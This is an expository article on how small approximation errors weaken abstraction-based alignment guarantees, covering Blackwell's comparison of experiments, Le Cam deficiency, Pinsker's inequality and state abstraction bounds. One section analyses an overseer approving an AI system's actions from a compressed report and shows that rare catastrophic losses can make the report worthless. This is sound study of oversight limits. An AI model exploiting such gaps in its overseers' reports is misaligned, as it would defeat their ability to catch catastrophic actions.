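# How approximation error propagates through abstraction-based alignment guarantees

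## What is a guarantee that rests on an abstraction?

An abstraction, or summary, is a variable computed from more detailed data, perhaps with some added randomness, and used in place of that data. For example, the temperature of a gas stands in for the motions of an enormous number of molecules, and "El Niño" stands in for winds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific. Both deliberately omit information because the full description is too large to work with.

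AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, depends heavily on abstractions. A person who supervises an AI system usually sees a score or a short report, not the billions of numbers inside the system. A researcher who studies the inside of a trained network describes one part of it in a sentence. Such simplifications are useful because, as *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) points out, people often have a full model of a system that is too complicated for humans to understand.

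Any safety argument about the summary has to carry over to the system itself. Some theorems justify that step by showing that if a condition holds to within ε, a conclusion holds to within g(ε). Here ε (epsilon) is the amount by which the condition fails, in some stated measure, and the function g converts that amount into a limit on the damage. The simplest theorems assume ε is zero and conclude that there is no damage. Real systems almost never meet the condition exactly, so the practical question is how g behaves when ε is just above zero.

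### What the guarantees promise

Some guarantees concern decisions and promise that an agent that sees only the summary will do nearly as well as one that sees everything. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) proved several of these for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that moves between states, picks actions and collects rewards. They object that exact abstraction merges only identical situations, and often no two are identical, so they merge similar ones instead.

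One of their rules groups states by the scores of their actions. An action's score in a state is the total reward the agent would collect by taking it and then acting perfectly, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ for every step of delay. Two states may share a group only if their scores differ by at most ε for every action. An agent that plans with the groups and then acts in the full world loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² compared with perfect play. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no agent can collect more than 10 in total, and with an ε of 0.01 the agent loses at most 2.

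Other guarantees concern translating concepts between agents that model the world differently. In a toy case from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks of a string of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a big, messy neural network. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which Bob's network must contain something that corresponds to the die's bias, in the sense that Alice's variables can be computed from Bob's internal variables. A concept that meets these conditions is called a natural latent. This matters for alignment because people care about things like friends and trees, and did so long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. An AI system that tries to serve those values has to find the same concepts in its own terms.

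A guarantee can also concern interventions, when a simplified causal model is used to predict what happens if somebody changes the system. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) illustrates this with El Niño. The detailed model has wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid of locations, and the simple one has a single wind variable and a single temperature variable. To predict the effect of a change in the wind, one can either run the detailed model and summarise the result, or summarise the change and run the simple model. The error is the gap between the two answers. If the gap is at most α for every permitted intervention and every background condition, the simple model is an approximate abstraction to within α. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) notes that at α = 0 the simple model loses no predictive accuracy.

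In this causal case, the guarantee follows almost directly from the definition, because α is the accuracy that the guarantee promises. The doubt is whether anyone has measured α properly. The measured error depends on what the modeller chooses to count, so a model that gets people's heights wrong is exact for a researcher who gives height no weight. It also depends on whether the modeller uses the worst case or an average. Beckers and colleagues point out that nobody who sets a room to 70°F worries about the intervention that superheats one corner and freezes the rest, so they also define a version that weights interventions by how likely they are. That seems right for heaters, but it is less obviously right when an optimiser is searching for the unlikely interventions where the abstraction fails.

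The same idea underlies much work on neural networks. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a description like "this component implements copying" is causally correct if interventions on the description have the same effects as interventions on the network. Researchers test this by running the network on one input while swapping in an internal value from another, and they usually report the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on that single figure. They sort the inputs into a region where the proposed explanation fits well and one where it does not. An explanation that is 90 per cent accurate overall may therefore be nearly perfect on most inputs and badly wrong on the rest, rather than slightly wrong everywhere.

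### A noisy bit

The measures of error are easiest to learn on a small example. Let X be a fair bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be the reading from an instrument that reports X wrongly with probability p. The instrument is a channel, which is a rule that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each input. If p = 0.1, an input of 0 produces the reading 0 with probability 0.9 and the reading 1 with probability 0.1. Every abstraction is a channel from data to summary, though many involve no randomness.

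Entropy measures uncertainty about the value of a random variable X. It is defined as H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)), summed over the possible values x, and is measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain entropy through the game of twenty questions. Suppose the answer is a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/4, and c or d with probability 1/8 each. The entropy is 1.75 bits, and a player who asks the best questions needs an average of 1.75 yes-or-no questions to find the answer. Entropy also measures compressibility. Harwood (2026), in *Condensation*, an introduction to a recent theory of abstraction, describes it as close to the average length of the shortest code for the outcomes.

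Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone sees Y. When p = 0.1, the reading is right nine times in ten, and the remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a 90:10 coin, 0.469 bits. The bit's entropy was 1 bit before the reading, so the mutual information between the bit and the reading is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which means a 90 per cent accurate instrument provides only a little over half of the information about the bit.

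A second instrument reads the same bit and makes its own, unrelated errors. The two readings agree 82 per cent of the time, so they are not independent. But if X is 0, both instruments show 0 with probability 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9, and the probabilities of the other combinations multiply in the same way. This is conditional independence: for someone who knows X, learning one reading doesn't help predict the other. If nobody can observe X directly, X is also a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what people do observe. Here X explains all of the agreement between the instruments.

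Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), measures failures of conditional independence. It is the number of bits A still provides about B once C is known, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. It is zero for the two readings given X, and 0.211 bits for X and the second reading given the first. A summary that keeps the first reading and drops the second therefore loses 0.211 bits about the state of the world, and this loss is the kind of ε that matters for abstractions.

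Two more measures compare whole probability distributions. Before the reading, an observer gives the bit's values the probabilities (0.5, 0.5); after a reading of 0, they become (0.9, 0.1). The KL divergence of the later distribution P from the earlier one Q is the expected log-ratio Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), which is 0.531 bits. This matches the mutual information, which is the average of this divergence over the possible readings. Swapping P and Q gives 0.737 bits, and this asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a distance. It also has no upper limit, and is infinite if P gives some chance to an event that Q rules out.

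Total variation, by contrast, always lies between 0 and 1, because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For these two distributions, it is 0.4. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing one distribution with the other changes the expected payoff of a fixed action by at most the total variation. Le Cam's deficiency uses total variation to measure how badly one source of data imitates another.

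By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence in natural-log units (multiply bits by 0.693). In the example, this gives 0.429, close to the true 0.4. Because of the square root, the bound shrinks slowly. A divergence of 0.01 bits still allows some event's probability to shift by 0.059, and making the divergence a hundred times smaller reduces that shift only tenfold. No general bound limits KL divergence in terms of total variation. If P gives an event a probability of 0.001 and Q gives it zero, the total variation can be as small as 0.001 while the divergence is infinite. A theorem with a small ε in one measure may therefore guarantee little or nothing in another.

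### What happens as the error grows

Some guarantees degrade in proportion to ε. Suppose an agent bets on the noisy bit and wins 1 for a correct guess. It always wins if it sees the bit itself, but wins only 1 − p on average if it sees just the reading (for p up to one half), so the noise lowers its average winnings by exactly p. The bound that Abel and colleagues proved is also proportional to ε, as is the one that Wentworth and Lorell apply to a coin of unknown bias. Suppose someone flips the coin in two batches of 1000. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Their theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's true bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, twice as much.

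Whether the loss is proportional to the error depends on how the loss is measured, however. At p = 0.001, the noisy reading loses about 0.011 bits, eleven times p, because the entropy curve is infinitely steep at zero. The loss still goes to zero as the noise does. Entropy bounds like this one and square-root bounds like Pinsker's are therefore still usable for small errors, but they need a much smaller ε than a proportional bound would to give the same protection.

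A jump is worse, and one occurs in a strict measure of what two variables have in common, which Gács and Körner studied in 1973. It is the entropy of the richest variable that each of the two determines exactly on its own. By this measure, the bit and its reading share 1 bit if p is zero and nothing if p is anything above zero. Because a 0 sometimes reads as 0 and sometimes as 1, anything that both X and Y determine must take the same value for both readings, so it is constant. Banerjee (2015), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems based on common information*, describes the same discontinuity in a larger example, where common information drops from 1 bit to 0 at any noise "howsoever small". Common information is also zero for pairs of Gaussian variables, according to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022).

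| Flip probability p | Loss from betting on the reading | Mutual information (bits) | Gács–Körner common information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.919 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.001, the reading is almost as good as the bit itself for betting and carries nearly all of its information, but the exact notion of sharing has already collapsed. Good values in the first two columns therefore don't support an argument that needs the last one.

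A bound can also be continuous at zero but grow too large to be informative. Abel and colleagues call their own bound "meaningless" once it reaches the largest total reward that any agent could collect. For the rule above, this happens when ε reaches (1−γ)/2. With γ = 0.9, that is 0.05, for a total reward of up to 10. With γ = 0.99, which makes the agent look about ten times further ahead, it is 0.005, for a total reward of up to 100. Pinsker's inequality also stops being informative above about 2.9 bits of divergence, where its bound on total variation exceeds 1, the largest value total variation can take.

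An agent may do well in practice even when the bound proved for it is empty, because the proof may be loose. But sometimes a counterexample shows that no better proof exists. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives one for translation, in which the gap between two agents' concepts is exponentially large in the divergence between their predictions. Distinguishing a loose proof from a real failure requires either a sharper theorem or an example that attains the bound.

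The answers to several questions determine which alignment arguments still hold when ε is above zero. When does a summary lose nothing, whatever decision someone wants to make with it, and does a summary that loses very little stay nearly as useful? How do errors add up when one abstraction sits on top of another, or when an agent plans through an abstraction for thousands of steps and optimises against its flaws? For translation between minds, the first question is how often the exact conditions can hold. The next are what is lost when they hold only approximately, whether a sharp concept can replace a blurred one, and what remains if two minds' predictions only nearly agree.

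## When is a summary exactly as good as the full data?

A summary can be as good as the full data for one purpose and much worse for another. Suppose someone only wants to guess the fair bit from the earlier example, using the instrument that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that a second reading of the same quality does not improve the guess. If the readings agree, the guess stays the same, and if they disagree, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance of a correct guess is therefore 0.9 with one reading or two.

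The second reading becomes valuable if a correct guess wins 1, a wrong guess loses 9, and the agent may decline to bet. With one reading, the average gain from betting is 0. With two, the agent bets only when they agree and gains 0.81 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.72 on average. A summary that drops the second reading therefore loses all of this profit, even though it lost nothing in the first bet. If we don't know what a summary will be used for, we can call it as good as the data only after comparing the two over every possible decision.

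### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell worked out how to do this. The theory starts from a set of possible states of the world, one of which is true. An experiment assigns each state a probability distribution over the data. If there are finitely many states and outcomes, the experiment can be written as a table of probabilities with one row for each state. The table for the noisy instrument has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

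A decision problem adds a set of actions and a loss for each action in each state. The agent sees the outcome of the experiment but not the state, then picks an action, perhaps at random. Experiment P is at least as good as experiment Q if, for every set of actions, every assignment of losses and every prior probability distribution over the states, an agent with P can get an expected loss at least as low as an agent with Q can.

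Experiment Q is a garbling of P if some channel M turns the outcomes of P into outcomes with the distribution of Q, in every state at once:

Q(y|s) = Σₓ P(x|s) M(y|x).

The state s doesn't appear in M because whoever reprocesses the data doesn't know the state either. For example, an instrument with an 18 per cent error rate is a garbling of one with a 10 per cent error rate. If the better instrument's reading is flipped with probability 0.1, the result is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, whichever value the bit has.

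By the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem, P is at least as good as Q in every decision problem exactly when Q is a garbling of P. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that a garbling is never better than the original experiment and proved the converse for two states, but left the general converse open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction.

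One direction is easy to prove. Suppose Q is a garbling of P, and one agent has a decision rule for Q. A second agent, who has only P, can pass the outcome of P through M and apply the same rule to the result. In every state, this result has the same distribution as an outcome of Q, so the expected loss is also the same. The second agent can therefore always match the first, and may do better by using P directly.

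To prove the other direction, suppose Q is not a garbling of P. Each experiment can be represented as a point with one coordinate for each pair of a state and an outcome. The garblings of P form a closed convex set, because a mixture of two channels is a channel. Q lies outside that set, so a hyperplane separates them. This means there is a number L(s, y) for each coordinate such that Σ L(s, y) Q(y|s) is smaller than the same sum for any garbling of P.

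We can treat L(s, y) as the loss from taking action y in state s, with all states equally likely. An agent with Q can take action y on seeing y. An agent with P must choose a rule that turns outcomes into actions. Any such rule is a channel, so applying it to P gives a garbling of P, which has a higher expected loss than the strategy available with Q. P is therefore worse than Q in this decision problem, which proves the theorem for finite experiments.

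The definition of "at least as good" allows a different way of using P for each decision problem, so it is somewhat surprising that one channel M works for all of them. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, derives this channel from a game in which one player picks the losses and the other picks the garbling. The second player has an equilibrium garbling that does well against all losses at once, and it reproduces Q exactly.

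The theorem assumes that reading and computing take no time or effort. A person with a complete record of an AI system's internal activity is therefore never worse off, in Blackwell's sense, than a person with a one-page report, because the first person could write the report from the record, though in practice they may not have time.

### Sufficient summaries

Every summary is a garbling of the data it comes from, so the data are always at least as good. The summary is exactly as good if the data are also a garbling of the summary. *Le Cam meets LeCun* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2014) describes a summary as sufficient if some channel turns it back into the data without knowing the state. The channel only has to produce fake data with the right distribution in every state, not recover the actual data.

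The obvious candidate for this channel is the conditional distribution of the data given the summary. It qualifies if it is the same in every state, which is the usual textbook definition of a sufficient statistic. The Fisher–Neyman factorisation gives a quick test. A summary t(x) is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

P(x|s) = g(t(x), s) h(x),

where the state appears only in the first factor, and the first factor depends on the data only through the summary. To get the channel back to the data, divide P(x|s) by the total probability of all data sets with the same summary. The factor g cancels, which leaves h(x) divided by a sum of values of h, and no state.

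The standard example is n independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias θ. A sequence with k heads has probability θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which depends on the sequence only through k, so the number of heads is sufficient. For ten flips, this replaces 1,024 possible sequences with 11 possible counts. If seven flips land heads, each of the 120 sequences with seven heads has probability 1/120 whatever the bias is. Someone who knows only the count can write down seven heads and three tails in random order, and this new sequence is as good as the original for any decision about the bias.

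Sufficient summaries can be very short. *A Theory of Feature Learning* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) notes that for finitely many states, the list of posterior probabilities (the probabilities of the states after seeing the data) is always sufficient. For a yes-or-no question, a single number is therefore an exactly sufficient summary of even an enormous data set. But computing that number requires the exact distribution of the data in each state.

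Mutual information works well as a test of exact sufficiency. No garbling can increase the information about the state. If every state has some chance of being true, a summary keeps all the information its data carry about the state only if it is sufficient, according to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*. A summary that loses no information is therefore as good as the full data for any decision. Mutual information is a less reliable guide when a summary loses some information, or when neither of two summaries is a garbling of the other.

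### Most experiments cannot be ranked

Suppose two monitors check a system for a fault. The first never raises a false alarm but misses 10 per cent of faults. The second catches every fault but raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of sound systems. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) uses a pair of channels like this. If faulty and sound systems are equally common, the two monitors provide the same amount of information.

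Suppose an agent earns 2 for catching a fault and 1 for passing a sound system. It then earns 1.4 on average with the first monitor and 1.45 with the second. Swapping the two rewards swaps the averages, so neither monitor is a garbling of the other.

Under Blackwell's test for experiments with two states and two outcomes, the better experiment must be able to move the agent's beliefs at least as far in both directions. An alarm from the first monitor makes a fault certain, but its silence leaves a 1 in 11 chance of a fault. The second monitor's silence rules a fault out, but its alarm raises the probability only to 10 in 11. Each monitor can move beliefs further in one direction, so they cannot be ranked.

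Rankings do exist in some useful cases. In one of Blackwell's examples, a statistician knows how common two traits are and wants to find out whether they are independent or linked at one specified rate. The statistician can sample from any of four groups: people with the first trait, people without the first, people with the second, or people without the second. Sampling from the rarest group is best for every decision. But Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, describe being ranked as "a demanding condition", even with only two states.

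The condition is even stricter with three states. An instrument that shows 1 with probability 0, ½ and 1 in states A, B and C separates A from C perfectly. Blackwell pointed out that it is better than another two-outcome instrument only if the other instrument's probability of showing 1 in B is exactly halfway between its probabilities in A and C. For example, an instrument with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 is a garbling of the first, but it would not be if the 0.5 were 0.501.

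A bet that pays 1 in A or C and costs 2 in B shows why. The agent may decline it. If the states are equally likely, the first instrument is useless for this bet, because the expected winnings are zero whatever it shows. An agent with the second instrument can bet whenever it shows 0, for an expected gain of (0.6 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.499)/3, or about 0.0007. Because of this small gain, the first instrument does not rank above the second, even though it is far better for telling A from C.

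More data can sometimes restore a ranking between two experiments. Blackwell proved that if one experiment is at least as good as another, n independent runs of it are at least as good as n runs of the other. He asked whether the converse holds, and an example from Mu and colleagues shows that it doesn't. One experiment in their example gives a slightly lower chance of correctly guessing which of two states is true, 0.5625 against 0.565, yet large enough samples from it are better for every decision. For two states, they showed that large samples from one experiment are better in this way when it has higher Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. Their result excludes some ties between the most extreme outcomes.

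They conjectured a similar condition for more states, but Liu (2026) disproved it in *Blackwell Boundaries*. In Liu's counterexample, one instrument shows 1 with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three states, and the other with probability 0.4, 0.5 and 0.733. The first has the higher KL divergence between every pair of states. When the states are equally likely, it provides 0.185 bits about the state, while the second provides 0.058. But one reading from the first is worthless for the bet above, while one reading from the second earns 0.044. Two readings from the first are enough to make it useful for that bet, but Liu proved that at every sample size, the second instrument is better for some decision.

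### More information can be less useful

Liu's pair shows that an instrument with three times the information can be the wrong choice. Rauh and colleagues found a stranger case, in which blurring the state before measuring it improves the measurement.

There are three states, 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. An agent chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 in state 1, the other gives a reward of 1 in state 2, and neither gives a reward in state 0. The agent can look at either of two signals, each showing 0 or 1 equally often.

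| What the agent sees | Probability of state 0 | State 1 | State 2 | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal shows 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| First signal shows 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second signal shows 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Second signal shows 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first signal provides 0.31 bits about the state and the second provides 0.66 bits, but the agent earns 1/2 on average using the first and only 3/8 using the second. Much of the second signal's information is about state 0, where the agent's choice doesn't matter. In state 1, where it does, the second signal shows 0 only a third of the time, so the agent often confuses state 1 with state 2.

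The first signal is a blurred version of the second. It merges states 0 and 1 into one group. When the true state is in that group, one of the two states is picked at random and fed into the second signal's channel. The agent benefits because, in state 1, this raises the chance of seeing 0 from 1/3 to 2/3.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which covers garbling. Garbling adds noise to an experiment's output, which can never help. Here the noise goes into the input, so it changes which states are hard to tell apart from the output, and for some decisions the new confusions are less harmful.

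The effect also depends on the agent having to rely on a signal. An agent who could see directly whether the state is in the merged group would earn 5/8, the maximum possible here. Rauh and colleagues mention brain scans and GDP as similarly coarse proxies for neural activity and prosperity. If measurements simulated from a proxy lead to better decisions than the real measurements do, that isn't evidence that the simulated measurements are more accurate.

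Rauh and colleagues cite a 1975 result by Körner and Marton that one summary can have higher mutual information with the state than another, for every possible distribution of the states, and still not come above it in Blackwell's ranking. This matters for machine learning methods that choose a compressed representation by how many bits it keeps about a target, because a representation that keeps more bits may still be worse for the decision somebody eventually makes with it.

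### How exact sufficiency breaks

Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the set of states being considered. If a coin's flips are independent, the number of heads is sufficient for its bias. Suppose the states also include coins that tend to repeat their previous result. Five heads followed by five tails is then evidence for such a coin, and ten strictly alternating flips are evidence against it. Both sequences have five heads, so the number of heads is no longer sufficient.

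Van Rooyen and Williamson proved that a summary is as good as the full data for every possible target and loss function exactly when one can reconstruct the data from it without error. A report that is sufficient for judging whether an AI system completed its task may therefore contain nothing about how the system did so, and proving that the report is sufficient for the first question gives no assurance about the second.

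The assumed distribution can also be slightly wrong even when the states are right. For example, wear might make a coin's chance of heads 0.01 higher on the second flip than on the first. Without wear, if two flips give one head and one tail, either order is equally likely, whatever the coin's bias. With this wear, the probability that the head came first is 0.490 if the first flip's chance of heads is 0.5, and 0.471 if it is 0.9.

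The order is now weak evidence about the bias. No channel can restore the order from the count without depending on which coin was used, so the count is no longer sufficient. The full sequence is therefore strictly better than the count for some decision, by Blackwell's theorem.

The count would remain sufficient if the wear multiplied the odds of heads by the same factor for every coin. One order would become more likely than the other, but by a ratio that doesn't depend on the bias, so the factor h in the factorisation would absorb the change. There is no particular reason to expect real disturbances to take this form.

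If the coin is equally likely to start at 0.5 or 0.9, ignoring the order of the two flips loses about 0.00007 bits of information about which value it started at. Blackwell's criterion doesn't distinguish this summary from one that discards both flips, because it only tests whether a summary is sufficient, and neither is. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) describes Blackwell's order as the exact case of a quantitative theory built on Le Cam's deficiency.

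## Does a nearly sufficient summary stay nearly as useful?

In 1964 the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced deficiency, which measures how far a summary is from being sufficient. It is the smallest error anyone can achieve when simulating the full data from the summary alone.

### Deficiency

Let P_s be the distribution of the data in state s, and Q_s the distribution of the summary. Someone who has the summary can feed it into a channel K to produce fake data, whose distribution in state s is KQ_s. The deficiency of the summary relative to the data is

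δ = inf_K sup_s TV(KQ_s, P_s),

where TV is total variation. Each channel gets a score from the state in which its fakes are worst, and the deficiency is the score of the best channel. (The symbols inf and sup mean minimum and maximum, but also cover limits that nothing quite reaches.) As with a garbling, the channel must be the same in every state. With finitely many states, a deficiency of 0 means that the summary is sufficient.

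Someone who knows only that the worn coin's two flips gave one head has to invent the order. The head came first with probability 0.490 if the coin started at 0.5, and 0.471 if it started at 0.9. Putting the head first with probability 0.485 gives a total variation distance of 0.0024 from the true distribution in either case. No other channel has a smaller worst-case distance, so the deficiency is 0.0024. Discarding both flips would give a deficiency of 0.282, more than a hundred times as large.

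In the noisy bit example, the full data are the bit itself and the summary is a reading that is wrong with probability p, where p is below one half. Passing on the reading unchanged gives the wrong bit with probability p in either state, so the deficiency is at most p. Any channel turns a reading of 0 into 0 with some probability a, and a reading of 1 into 1 with some probability b. Its error probabilities in the two states add up to 2(1 − p) − (a + b)(1 − 2p). This sum is smallest when a and b are both 1, where it equals 2p, so every channel has an error probability of at least p in one of the states, and the deficiency is exactly p.

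Deficiency also compares experiments that Blackwell's order cannot rank. One monitor in the previous section misses 10 per cent of faults, and the other raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of sound systems. Someone with the first monitor can imitate the second by turning 18 per cent of its silences, chosen at random, into alarms. The probability of an alarm is then off by 0.082 whether the system is faulty or sound. This is the smallest worst-case error possible, so the deficiency is 0.082, and by symmetry it is the same in the other direction.

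### What a small deficiency guarantees

Le Cam's randomisation criterion connects this imitation error to decisions. If the deficiency is at most ε, then for any loss between 0 and 1 and any decision rule that uses the data, some rule that uses only the summary has an expected loss at most ε higher in every state. The survey *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) presents this as an equivalence, so a summary that can match every rule this closely for every such loss must have a deficiency of at most ε.

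The proof that a small deficiency is enough follows the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. An agent with the summary simulates data from it and applies the rule to the simulated data. In each state, the distributions of the simulated and real data differ by at most ε in total variation, so the expected loss changes by at most ε. The converse needs a minimax argument like the one used to prove Blackwell's theorem.

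*Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) gives the criterion as an exact formula for finitely many states. The deficiency equals the largest amount by which an agent with the data can outperform an agent with the summary, over all priors and all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The bound therefore cannot be tightened. For the noisy bit, the task of guessing the bit reaches the bound, with a loss of p. For the monitors, the worst case is a setting where ten systems in eleven are faulty and a correct verdict has a payoff of 1. The average payoff is then 0.991 with the monitor that catches every fault and 0.909 with the other.

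The formula also covers people who keep several partial summaries and consult one after they learn what the decision is. Wang proved that the worst loss from choosing between the summaries equals the deficiency of a lottery that picks one at random and reveals which one it picked. In one of Wang's examples, there are three states. One summary shows only whether the state is the first, and another shows only whether it is the third. Each summary alone has a deficiency of 1/2 compared with knowing the state, but the worst loss from choosing between them is 1/3.

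Statisticians use deficiency to carry a proof from a convenient model to a realistic one. In *On statistical Calderón problems*, Abraham and Nickl (2019) studied a kind of medical imaging that infers the electrical conductivity inside a body from currents at its surface. They first proved that a method recovers the conductivity in an idealised model with continuous measurements. Real devices have a finite number of electrodes, so they then bounded the deficiency of the electrode data relative to the idealised data. This deficiency goes to zero as the noise falls, if the number of electrodes grows fast enough (in three dimensions, faster than the inverse square of the noise level). A method with the same accuracy must therefore exist for electrodes. Their loss is 1 if the reconstruction misses by more than a stated margin and 0 otherwise, so it stays within the range the criterion requires.

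### Rare disasters, unbounded losses and new states

If losses run from 0 to M instead of 0 to 1, the extra loss can be as large as Mε. This matters most when one mistake is far worse than all the others.

Suppose an overseer approves or blocks an AI system's actions. The full record shows whether an action is catastrophic, and a short report is right 99.9 per cent of the time, whether or not the action is catastrophic. This is the noisy bit again, with a deficiency of 0.001. Let the loss be 1 for blocking a harmless action and 1,000,000 for approving a catastrophic one. An overseer with the full record loses nothing, while one who follows the report has an expected loss of 1,000 on each catastrophic action, which is the full Mε. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, the average loss is about 0.1 per action, a tenth of the loss from blocking a harmless action.

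If a catastrophe instead causes a loss of 100 million, an action reported as harmless still has a one in 10 million chance of being catastrophic, so allowing it has an expected loss of 10. The overseer does best to ignore the report and block everything, which gives up the entire benefit of the system. The report is now worthless, although its accuracy and deficiency haven't changed. We therefore can't tell much about safety from a deficiency without also knowing the size of the worst loss.

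The criterion gives no bound for losses that have no upper limit. Suppose the state can be any whole number. The record always shows the number, and the summary shows it too, except that one time in a thousand it is blank. The summary's deficiency is 0.001. If the loss is the squared error of a guess, an agent with the record has zero loss, but an agent with a blank summary has to guess. In a state where that guess is off by 1,000, the expected loss from using the summary is 1,000, and where it is off by a million, the expected loss is a billion.

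The criterion covers any decision about the original states, even one nobody had in mind when measuring the deficiency, but it doesn't cover new states. Abraham and Nickl note that deficiency cannot rise when the set of states shrinks, but it can rise sharply when the set grows. For ten independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads has a deficiency of zero. If we add one more possible state, a machine that always produces five heads followed by five tails, the deficiency rises to 0.197. A forger who sees five heads must now decide how often to write down the machine's sequence, and writing it often enough to imitate the machine makes it appear too often for a fair coin.

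An auditor might prove that a report is nearly sufficient for telling apart all the known ways an AI system can go wrong. That proof gives no bound for unknown failures.

### From lost information to lost payoff

Machine learning researchers more often measure a summary by the information it discards than by its deficiency. Suppose a summary discards ε nats (about 1.44ε bits) of information about the state. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the best average loss with the summary is at most √(ε/2) higher than the best average loss with the data.

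The argument again uses fake data, which the agent now draws from the conditional distribution of the data given the summary, averaged over a prior on the states. The agent then applies the best rule for real data to the fake data. The joint distribution of state, summary and real data has a KL divergence of exactly ε from the same joint distribution with fake data. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation between the two is at most √(ε/2), which limits the average extra loss.

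*Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) derives the bound M√(ε/2) for losses between 0 and M, which recovers an earlier result by Györfi and colleagues. It also derives the bound σ√(2ε) for unbounded losses, provided that the loss of the best full-data rule, given the summary, has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This partly repairs the failure for unbounded losses, but using the bound requires knowing σ, and a rare disaster makes σ large.

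The square root weakens the bound for small losses of information, but it is unavoidable. An instrument that is right 51 per cent of the time gives only 0.0002 nats of information about a fair bit. Discarding its reading lowers the chance of a correct guess by 0.01, from 0.51 to 0.50, and the bound is also 0.01. For classification, *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) likewise uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the rise in the lowest achievable error rate, and gives a construction showing that the bound is of the right order.

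The table compares four summaries. The third column is the bound, the fourth is the largest average loss that can actually occur in any decision with losses between 0 and 1, and the fifth is the deficiency, which uses the worst state instead of the average.

| Summary | Information lost (nats) | √(ε/2) | Largest average loss | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of a fair bit, wrong 0.1% of the time | 0.0079 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
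| No report on a bit that is 1 once in 1,000 | 0.0079 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| No report of a reading that is right 51% of the time | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Number of heads in two flips of the worn coin | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |

Information loss doesn't even rank these summaries correctly by usefulness. Discarding the 51 per cent reading loses about a fortieth as much information as the slightly noisy reading does, but the resulting loss in a decision can be up to ten times as large.

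The first two rows lose exactly the same amount of information, but their deficiencies differ by a factor of 500. Omitting a rare bit from the summary looks harmless on average because the bit is nearly always 0, but a reader of the summary can't tell when it is 1. If a 1 means that a system is about to fail, the average loss is small only because failures are rare, and it offers no protection if the prior is wrong or if something searches for the states in which the summary is worst. Wang notes that fixing a single prior gives a different criterion from deficiency. A small loss of information can support a claim about average performance under that prior, but not about every state.

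### Learned features

Features in machine learning are abstractions, because a system computes them from raw data and uses them in place of the data. Van Rooyen and Williamson also applied Le Cam's theory to approximate features. They defined the feature gap as the lowest expected loss with the features minus the lowest expected loss with the data, and proved that it equals an average regret. The regret for each data point is the extra expected loss from choosing the action that looks best given the features instead of the one that is best given the full data. Both losses are calculated using the probabilities given the full data.

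Suppose the agent states a probability for each possible answer, and its loss is the logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave to the true one. Under this "log loss", the regret is a KL divergence, and the feature gap is exactly the information lost. A method that keeps as much information as possible is therefore optimising for log loss in particular, and only the square-root bound connects its success to other losses.

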